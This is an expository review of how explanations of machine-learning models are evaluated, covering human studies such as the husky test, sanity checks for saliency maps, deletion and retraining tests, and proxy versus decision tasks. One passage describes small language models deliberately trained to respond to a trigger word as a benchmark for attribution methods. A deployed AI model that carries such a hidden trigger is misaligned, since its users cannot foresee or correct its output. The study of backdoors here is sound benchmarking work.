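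An unsuspected cue is hard to find because a heat map can highlight a hospital tag only in an image that contains one, and a TCAV user has to think of testing for tags. Ribeiro and colleagues spared their students this problem by including both revealing mistakes among the ten photographs.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some methods may reveal cues unknown to the user. But its evidence is a computed score, and people may overlook differences between explanations that a computer can measure.

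### The husky test with stronger controls

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky test with 242 Mechanical Turk workers, but replaced the question about trust with forward simulation. In each of three rounds, workers studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones without seeing any explanation. The model was wrong about half of the photographs, so being able to tell wolves from huskies did not help workers predict its answers.

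Each worker belonged to one of eight groups. Six groups saw different types of heat map while they studied, and one saw no explanation. The last saw a placebo, which was a map of whatever stands out in the photograph, computed without the model. If heat maps help only because colours on a picture make people look harder, the placebo should help too.

The placebo didn't help. In the last round, the placebo group predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for the group without explanations. The group that saw heat maps from Grad-CAM, the best method, scored 84.1%. Two other methods also helped significantly, with scores of about 78%. LIME was not among the six methods tested, although one of the successful ones, Occlusion, similarly works by covering parts of the picture. The results strongly support the basic 2016 finding that a heat map can help people see that a model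 is using snow, and they rule out both practice and extra attention as the whole explanation.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, presents the experiment again. But the experiment tests an obvious cue, and workers who see a model get half its answers wrong have good reason to suspect that it isn't relying on the animals.

### How obvious the cue is

Colin and colleagues ran the same procedure on two species of fox that a standard image classifier often confused, and none of the six methods helped. The researchers suggest that a heat map shows people where to look but not what to look for. A bright patch over snow is easy to interpret, but one over a fox's ear could refer to the ear's shape, its colour or the length of its fur.

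The ranking of the methods changed as well. On a third problem, telling apart two families of leaves, one of the best methods was Saliency, a plain heat map that had been among the worst for the huskies. A developer who chose a method by its husky test score would not have picked Saliency.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, planted subtler cues. They invented two block animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In drawings where the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies tended to be red and Peekies blue, and the model learned to use colour as a clue. Crowd workers then judged whether the model relied on each of five attributes, including the colour and an irrelevant background.

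The comparison group got a grid of 50 drawings sorted by the model's confidence in its answer. This baseline is demanding but fair, since anyone who can run a model can make such a grid. Sixt and colleagues point out that the public discovered the racial bias of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm in much this way, by looking at its output.

After exclusions, 192 workers remained. Workers who saw the grid judged 80.8% of the attributes correctly. Those who saw counterfactuals, drawings that changed gradually until the model's answer flipped, scored 84.5%, which was not significantly better. A third group saw highlighted regions that were supposed to represent concepts the model used. They scored about 32%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

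The counterfactuals did help with the planted colour cue, which 82% of workers found, compared with 59% of those with the grid. But they also changed the background very slightly, and some workers took this to mean that the background mattered. Only 79% correctly dismissed it, compared with 96% in the grid group.

### What the question gives away

The students in the husky test had to say how the algorithm told the animals apart, first without the explanations and then with them. Someone who gets the same question twice will probably look for a reason to change the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose students who knew about false cues, because they thought the task required that knowledge.

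People who are just using an AI system may not look for flaws at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, an online study of AI decision support, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised by how little time participants often spent on the explanations. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether crowd workers would notice that a model was discriminatory while it advised them on an ordinary task, predicting whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam. Additions such as accuracy statistics, which the researchers call "trust junk", led people to support the model without good reason.

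People can also notice a flaw without rejecting the model. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers dropped that question. This makes the negative results of Adebayo and colleagues harder to interpret, because they measured only willingness to recommend. In their 2020 study, most of the people who rated the background model said the heat map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. They had apparently seen the problem but were unsure how much it mattered.

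### The missing sound classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues showed their students only a flawed wolf classifier. The number of students who trusted it fell from 10 to 3 after they saw the explanations, but trust might have fallen for any classifier, because explanations of sound models can also look odd.

The influential training images in the 2022 study had this effect. Among people without a warning, they lowered the rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, but they did the same to the sound model, so the drop is not evidence that people spotted the flaw. Heat maps carry a similar risk. In checks without human subjects, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps tended to highlight a planted tag even when the model ignored it. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise concludes that a feature's prominence drives explanations, whether or not the feature is informative for the task.

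False alarms matter a great deal if most models are sound. Suppose a company reviews 100 models, five of which rely on a false cue. After seeing the explanations, 24 of the 27 students did not trust the flawed model. If the company's reviewers rejected flawed models at the same rate, they would catch four or five. If the explanations also led them to reject 40% of the sound models, they would discard 38 of those, and only about one in ten rejected models would be flawed. If they rejected 5% of the sound models instead, nearly half of the rejected models would be flawed. The husky test did not measure how often explanations lead people to reject sound models, so either rate is possible.

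The Mechanical Turk workers who chose between two text classifiers had a better-designed task in this respect, because general suspicion couldn't help them decide which was worse. The husky test could take the same form, with a second classifier trained on wolves and huskies in all kinds of weather.

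## Heat maps: checks that need no human subjects

People who drew a wrong conclusion from a heat map in the husky test or its successors may have misread the map, or the map may have misrepresented the model. Researchers can test by computer, without human subjects, whether a map is faithful to the model.

### How a gradient heat map works

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "wolf". The gradient for a pixel is the change in the wolf score divided by the change in the pixel's brightness, when that change is very small. It is written ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients of all the pixels in one pass. A gradient heat map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

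Suppose a model with two features computes the score S = 3x₁ − 2x₂. The gradients are 3 and −2 for every input, so x₁ looks more important. A popular method called gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 4, the products are 3 and −8, so x₂ looks more important. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while the product measures how much the feature contributes compared with a value of zero.

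There are many variations. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, which helps when a score is so near its maximum that small changes to the image barely affect it. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop discards negative values as it works back through the network, and its maps tend to look cleaner. Grad-CAM, the best method in Colin and colleagues' husky test, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. That layer represents the image as a coarse grid, so Grad-CAM highlights broad patches.

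### Replacing what the model has learned

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a faithful heat map should change a great deal if they replaced the weights with random numbers.

They tried this on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and on some smaller networks. In Inception they randomised the layers in 17 steps, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights were left. After each step they made new heat maps and compared them with the originals. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

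They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, the map can't be showing how the pictures relate to their labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the class, but fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs. The outline survives because both methods multiply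 by the pixel values, so a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever its gradient is.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no model. Some of the heat maps looked very similar to this output. An edge detector would outline the husky for any classifier, including one that uses only the snow. Someone who expects the classifier to use the animal would probably find that outline convincing.

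### Disputes about the randomisation test

The critics cited here argue that a heat map can stay the same for reasons other than being independent of the model. None of them defends maps that are independent of it.

The choice of pictures can affect whether a method passes a check that compares maps for trained and random networks. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network may highlight the digit, and so may a map for a random one. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built tasks where the two maps should differ. They put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of classes, which included espresso. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted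 both pictures for a random network. Guided Backprop therefore passes the check on this task, though Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the check may be too weak to separate the existing methods. Because they rely mainly on selected examples, their evidence that Guided Backprop can respond to the model is stronger than their evidence of how reliably it does.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to randomising a network's top layers first. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the layers above them receive no information about it and can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after the top layers are randomised, so the two maps must resemble each other to some extent.

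The similarity measures can also reward noise. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would get nearly the best possible score, because two patterns of noise are uncorrelated. Binder and colleagues suspect that gradient maps of deep networks do well partly because they are rather noisy. When the team covered parts of images with blurred patches instead of randomising the model, Guided Backprop clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result.

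In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried two repairs. One averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which made the gradient methods look worse and slightly narrowed the gap between methods. The other drops the comparison and measures how much more disordered a map becomes when the whole network is randomized. No method was best across their four combinations of network and dataset.

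Researchers still use the test, sometimes with adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common similarity score because of Binder and colleagues' results. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, applied the test to 40 apple images. After the final classifier and the last block of layers were randomised, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 when the next blocks were randomised too. *FedXCrop* counts this as a partial failure. But most of the network was still intact when the correlation was 0.81, so by Binder and colleagues' argument the high score may not be a fault in SmoothGrad. The test seems best suited to identifying methods whose maps stay similar even after complete randomisation, and poorly suited to ranking the others.

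### Deleting the important pixels

A deletion test changes the image and leaves the model alone. For a photograph that the model classifies as a wolf, the steps are:

1. Rank the pixels by their importance on the heat map.
2. Replace the top 10% with a filler, such as plain grey.
3. Run the model again and record the wolf score.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on, and plot the scores.

The faster the score falls, the more faithful the map is supposed to be. An insertion test starts with only filler and restores the most important pixels first, so a fast rise in the score is good.

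However, the model wasn't trained on pictures of wolves full of grey holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on the damaged photographs got 63.53% right. The remaining tenth still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because the images were so unlike its training data. A heat map could therefore score well by picking pixels whose removal causes the model to make mistakes, even if the model doesn't normally rely on them.

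The choice of filler also changes how the deletion test ranks methods, as Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* when they ran the test on more than 15 methods and over 2,000 images. They prove that this happens even in linear models like S = 3x₁ − 2x₂. Gradient × input gives the best possible order for deleting features if deletion sets them to zero, but the plain gradient does if deletion adds random noise, because the effect of the noise depends on a feature's weight and not on its value.

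Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the methods' insertion scores came from highly unnatural images. Picard and colleagues found that fillers that remove information well also quickly make images unnatural. They designed a filler for each model, which improves this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

### Retraining, and what it breaks

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They delete the pixels a heat map ranks as most important from every training and test image, train a new network from scratch, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, poor accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels probably held useful information. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking seemed to work, because deleting useless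 features also hurt the model. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they started deleting informative features.

On photographs, deleting the pixels chosen by any of three standard methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop) did less damage than deleting pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than random deletion. Two related methods, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging them, did far better.

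But retraining replaces the model that the heat map was meant to explain. An invented loan example shows why this matters. Suppose a bank has four facts about each applicant:

- A: whether its own records show high debt
- B: whether a credit bureau reports high debt, which always agrees with A
- C: whether the applicant is new in the job
- D: the weekday of the application

Half of the past borrowers repaid. Debt alone correctly predicts whether a borrower repaid in 90 cases out of 100, and time in the job alone does so in 70. The weekday does not help predict repayment. Errors from debt and time in the job are independent, so using both predicts repayment no better than using debt alone. The bank's model uses only A.

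| Deleted | Correct, bank's model (of 100) | Correct, newly trained model (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 |
| A | 50 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 90 |
| A and C | 50 | 90 |
| A and B | 50 | 70 |

A faithful attribution gives all the credit to A, and the plain deletion test supports it because the bank's model does no better than chance without A. After retraining, deleting A has no more effect than deleting the weekday, because the new model uses B instead. ROAR can even give the wrong explanation a better score. If we delete the top two features and retrain, a ranking that starts with A and C leaves accuracy at 90, while one that starts with B and A lowers it to 70. The second ranking therefore scores better, although the bank's model doesn't use B.

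Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems, the changed model and the duplicated information. They recommend deleting features in several stages and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy, which happens when the last copy of some information disappears. In the loan example, this would show that A and B matter together, but not which of them the bank's model uses.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a heat map always outlines the bird, for instance, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize.

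The shape of the holes also affects accuracy after retraining, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed with bird photographs in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. When they deleted a random half of the pixels and retrained, accuracy was 71%. When they deleted one random rectangle of the same area instead, it was 28%. Neither deletion used any information about a model. They then blurred finished heat maps without using the model or the images. This cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant meant to reduce ROAR's flaws. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the holes may explain some of those methods' success.

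### Test problems with a known answer

If researchers knew which features a model used, they could check a heat map against them. The husky test did this roughly, using planted flaws, and later work identifies the features more exactly.

One way to check a heat map is to control the data. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) pastes objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes and compares a classifier that names the object with one that names the scene. Heat maps should give the dog more credit for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) changes the labels so that the original content predicts them less well, then adds a watermark that does predict them. A model with high accuracy must be using the watermark. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles,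 squares and triangles on busy pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Its models reach about 99% accuracy, which suggests that they recognise the shapes, not the backgrounds.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) generates tables of numbers from known distributions, so researchers can increase the correlation between features and see whether a method performs worse, as it might with the bank's two debt records.

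*AttributionLab* (2023) notes that even when the data is controlled, a network may not use the features its designers intended. A network trained on the bank's data could use A, B or both, and the data alone wouldn't show which. The safest solution is to set the network's weights by hand.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) did this for several simple behaviours, and also trained ordinary networks on the same data. One behaviour is conflict, where one feature cancels the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests lower risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The table gives each method's average error on this problem, and lower is better.

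| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME (sparse version) | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Integrated Gradients ranks third on the hand-built network and narrowly first on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built network cancels a feature by pushing gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. So a method can fail because of how someone built the test network. But the trained network makes errors of its own, so when an attribution differs from the intended answer, the attribution may be wrong or the network may have learned something else.

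Lee and colleagues also trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. In the version that did so more reliably, the best method, which removes one piece of text at a time, gave the trigger word all the credit it should. In the other version, the same method scored 0.08 out of 1. The five methods ranked in the same order both times, even though the best one worked well on only one version.

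Known-answer problems are still useful for finding faults. A method that fails on a simple weighted sum is unlikely to work on a real network, and Lee and colleagues' tests exposed a discrepancy in a widely used software library's version of one method. Passing such tests is weaker evidence that a method works, and Lee and colleagues caution that performance on hand-built networks may not represent real-world performance.

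### When methods and metrics disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations of the same model in their daily work. Some conflict is inevitable, since gradients and gradient × input gave conflicting explanations even with only two features. The conflict would matter less if a metric could identify the better explanation, but the metrics also conflict.

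The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular faithfulness metrics, and that the method one metric ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their main case is the notice in which American lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing a loan.

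Suppose a different bank model starts every applicant at 10 points towards refusal. It adds 60 if either debt record is high and 30 if the applicant is new to their job. An applicant with both problems gets 100. One draft notice names the bank's own debt record as the reason, and another names the short time in the job.

Sufficiency, one of the three metrics, keeps only the named feature and blanks out the rest. The debt record alone gives 70 points and the new job alone gives 40, so the debt notice is better by this metric. Comprehensiveness blanks out only the named feature. Without the bank's debt record, the score is still 100, because the credit bureau's record triggers the same 60 points. Without the new job, the score falls to 70, so the job notice is better by this metric.

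The bank could settle this case by treating the two records as one reason, "high debt", which wins on both metrics, but in a photograph nobody knows in advance which pixels belong together. Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone who picks a metric has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) adds that researchers should compare a heat map with the best trivial alternative, not just a random one. In photographs, that alternative could be a map that always highlights the centre.

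### Why use computed metrics at all

Computed metrics are fast and repeatable. Picard and colleagues scored 14,000 explanations for their insertion tests, and another laboratory could run the same code on the same images. A comparable study with people would take months, and the participants would get tired or learn from earlier cases. A computed score also doesn't depend on whether a map looks right to a person. Someone looking at Guided Backprop's maps would have had little reason to suspect them, but the randomisation test showed that they at least needed further investigation.

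These checks still depend on human judgement. Researchers choose the filler, the similarity measure and the order of the layers, and Picard and colleagues warn that a researcher could pick a filler that favours a particular method.

A more basic objection is that a faithful explanation may help nobody. A complete list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful account of the network, but no loan applicant could use the list. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM both passed the randomisation test, but neither helped people with the two species of fox in Colin and colleagues' study.

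## Apartment prices and meals: predicting the model versus making the decision

Even a faithful explanation has to be tested on people. Researchers often use forward simulation, which asks people to predict the model's output, as Colin and colleagues did in their husky test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits the DARPA programme with formalising the idea and reports that other researchers have extended it to systems that generate text.

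Forward simulation is a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for the task the explanation is meant to support. In a decision task, people make their own decision and may use the AI's advice. Two groups of researchers directly compared the two kinds of task, one using apartment prices and the other using photographs of meals.

### Predicting a model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues recruited 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers for the first of four experiments. The workers saw a series of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, with eight facts about each, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway.

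Four groups also had the help of a model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and workers either saw its formula or saw only which facts went into it. The two-fact formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments, so the other four groups received the same advice and differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

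Workers practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed the price the model would predict (forward simulation), saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual selling price (the decision).

Workers who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's estimates far more accurately than the other groups. According to a later version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, the average error in predicting the model differed by as much as $129,000 between groups. Almost none of this gain carried over to the workers' own estimates of the selling price, where the average error differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

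The formula also had to be short to help. Workers who saw the eight-fact formula were worse at predicting the model's output than workers who saw no formula.

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better to copy it. But workers who saw a two-fact formula did not follow the model significantly more closely than workers whose eight-fact formula was hidden. Those who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

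### When the model made a large mistake

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of layout. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which workers saw rounded to $1.5 million.

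The researchers had expected the formula to help people notice such mistakes. Instead, workers who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's price for the invented apartment than workers who didn't (p = 0.003). Those who saw the two-fact formula estimated $1.48 million on average. For the real apartment, workers who saw a formula made larger errors than those who didn't, and workers with no model made the smallest errors.

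Three more experiments narrowed down the cause:

| Experiment | Workers | What changed | Did seeing the formula make mistakes harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to resemble the rest of the US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Workers estimated every price before they met the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | No forward simulation; half the workers saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

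Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distract people from the apartment itself. They also suspect the forward simulation step, in which workers predicted the model's price. Workers who knew the formula correctly predicted a very high price, which stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. Workers without the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they had a lower figure on the screen. Asking people to predict the model may therefore have made their decisions worse, but it can't be the whole cause, because the problem also appeared in the fourth experiment, which had no such step.

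This is unusually solid evidence that people can get better at predicting a model without making better decisions, because the study had 3,800 participants and its hypotheses were registered in advance. But the evidence is narrow, since all four experiments used simple formulas for prices in one neighbourhood, and the finding about mistakes is based on three unusual apartments, two of them invented.

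The formula was very useful to the researchers, who read it to work out where it would fail and designed the invented apartments accordingly. Being able to simulate a model probably helps someone looking for its weaknesses more than someone pricing apartments.

### Controls for a prediction test

Even as a measure of how well people understand a model, forward simulation can mislead. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built four controls into their experiment:

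- They tested people on different cases from the ones they explained. Some explanations include the model's predicted probability, which gives away the answer.
- They first measured how well people predicted the model after seeing the same examples without explanations. Otherwise the explanations would get the credit for what people had learned from the examples.
- They chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, as Colin and colleagues later did with the huskies.
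- They made people predict every case. If people could skip some, a rule that covered only a few cases would look better than it was.

Thirty-two undergraduates tried five explanation methods on film reviews and on records used to predict people's incomes. With LIME, their accuracy on the income records rose by 11 points from a baseline of about 71%, with a margin of error of 9 points. On the film reviews it rose by only one point.

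The only other clear gain came in counterfactual simulation, where people see the model's answer for one case and predict its answer for an edited version. Explanations that compared the case with a typical example raised accuracy by nearly 10 points. Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons and found two significant results, when about one would be expected by chance. The groups were also very small, some with only three or four people, so a useful method could easily have shown no clear gain.

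An explanation can be accurate and still not help. For example, a model rated a film review as positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for a rule that determines the model's answer, gave the rule that a review containing "bittersweet" is rated positive. An edited version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", and the model's answer flipped to negative. The rule didn't cover reviews without "bittersweet", so people couldn't use it to predict the change.

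The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's answers better after explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, the estimated effect of one extra rating point on prediction accuracy ranged from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points.

### The same meals with two different questions

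In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed Mechanical Turk workers 24 photographs of meals. An AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right for 18 of the 24 meals (75%).

For half of the meals, the explanation was four example photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the explanation contained a clue to the mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a careful reader could see that the example photographs showed a different food. In another, the ingredient list wrongly listed apples and beets as avocados and bacon.

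In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI. These are the results for people who saw explanations:

| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredient lists | Decision task: examples | Decision task: ingredient lists |
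|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Trust rating (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

Participants answer correctly in the proxy task if they predict the AI's output, and in the decision task if they judge the meal correctly.

People preferred the examples in the proxy task. In the decision task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them.

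Since each question had only two answers, the scores also measure appropriate reliance. With ingredient lists, people followed 81% of the AI's right recommendations and 52% of its wrong ones. With examples, they followed 78% of the right ones and 37% of the wrong ones.

The difference was small in practice because the AI made only three mistakes with each type of explanation. People got about 8.9 out of twelve meals right with examples and 8.7 with lists, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy. If people had kept the same habits with an AI that was right only half the time, they would have scored about 70% with examples and 64% with lists.

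These results are weaker evidence against proxy tasks than the paper's title suggests. People predicted the AI equally well with both explanations (64%), and their overall accuracy in the decision task was also about equal. The proxy scores missed the difference in how often people caught the AI's mistakes, which is a serious shortcoming. But people preferred the examples in the proxy task, so a designer who followed those preferences would have chosen the explanation that helped people catch mistakes. Following the preferences in the more realistic task would have led the designer to choose the worse explanation.

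### How far to trust the meals experiment

The comparison between examples and lists is fairly strong because each of the 65 people used both, but the comparison with the control groups is weaker. People with explanations got 74% right, people with only the recommendation got 68%, and people without AI got 46%, about the same as guessing.

The benefit of the AI is too large to doubt. The six-point benefit of explanations is less certain, because the control group had only 19 people. Judging by the published statistics, the test also treated about 2,000 answers from only 84 people as independent. One person's answers tend to be similar, so the reported p-value of 0.02 is probably too low. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, slightly more than the people who were given explanations.

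The reversal in preferences is harder to interpret because the two tasks differed in more than the question. Only people in the proxy task knew the true fat content. People in the decision task saw the AI's recommendation, which the explanations also stated, and earned $5 instead of $2. A list of ingredients is of little use to someone who already knows how fatty a meal is, but someone who has to estimate the fat may find it helpful as information about the meal. That could reverse the preference even if people paid equal attention in both tasks.

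Researchers can't remove all of these differences, because showing the recommendation in the proxy task would give away the answer. But they could have hidden the fat content in both tasks.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report that the main results were significant again. The results are therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but the tasks still differed in the same ways, so the repeats can't show which difference mattered.

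### Does a proxy task force people to pay attention?

Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is that people pay less attention to explanations when making decisions. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI, but in a decision task they can just accept its recommendation, and people tend to avoid mental effort when they can. In the proxy task, 61% of people said the ingredient lists required more thought than the examples. People in the decision task may have found the lists too demanding, skipped them and relied on the AI. They may also have thought that an AI with more demanding explanations must be more competent.

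The figures fit this account only partly. People followed more of the AI's wrong recommendations when they had lists, but they still followed right recommendations far more often than wrong ones, so they can't have accepted everything blindly. They probably got some of this ability to tell right from wrong recommendations from the lists, since people without AI did no better than guessing. The experiment didn't measure attention directly, for example by recording how long people looked at each explanation. But Spillner and colleagues found that people often spent little time on explanations in an online decision task, which supports the general idea.

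In another study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while saying their thoughts aloud. As in the proxy task, most favored the examples: eight preferred them, nine trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations, which would mean that thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people use a system, changes how they use it.

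The difference from the online decision task is unlikely to be due to chance, because if only 37% of people preferred examples, eight or more of 11 would do so about one time in fifty. But graduate students in a laboratory differ from Mechanical Turk workers in many ways besides talking aloud. One observation also conflicts with the main experiment. Many of the 11 said examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples.

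If attention is the problem, changing the procedure may help more than changing the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's. Similarly, in the third apartment experiment, people estimated all the prices first, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm.

### What satisfaction ratings measure

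Researchers can also use placebos like the one in Colin and colleagues' husky test to check satisfaction ratings. If people rate an explanation with no useful content as highly as a real one, their ratings don't measure the quality of the content. The idea comes from psychology, where Langer and colleagues found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

In the Social Security study by Shymanski et al., 189 people recruited through Prolific, another online platform, chose the age at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming their pensions. They practised on ten cases, and after each one they saw the best answer according to an online calculator. One group also received useful explanations, for example that a person with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group received placebos, such as being told that claiming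 at 70 would bring the person the most benefits in the long run. A third group received no explanations. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

| Practised with | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Placebo explanations | 3.05 |
| Useful explanations | 2.52 |

People who had useful explanations did better than people who had placebos (p = 0.0025), but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers ruled out a larger difference, which is better evidence of equal satisfaction than failing to find a difference.

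Placebo explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than having no explanations did, contrary to what the researchers expected. This result doesn't support the idea that people like anything that looks like an explanation.

People who were more satisfied with the practice session made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), and so did people who thought the explanations had given them more insight (−0.32). Satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to errors. However, people gave their ratings at the end, after seeing their error and bonus for every test case, so earning a good bonus may well have led them to rate the practice as more useful.

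In an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, the same group taught Mechanical Turk workers two attacking tactics (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*). In a placebo explanation, workers read that a move was "the most advantageous", while in a useful one they read that it "forks the king and rook with your pawn". Again, people did better in the test after useful explanations than after placebos, and their ratings didn't differ significantly.

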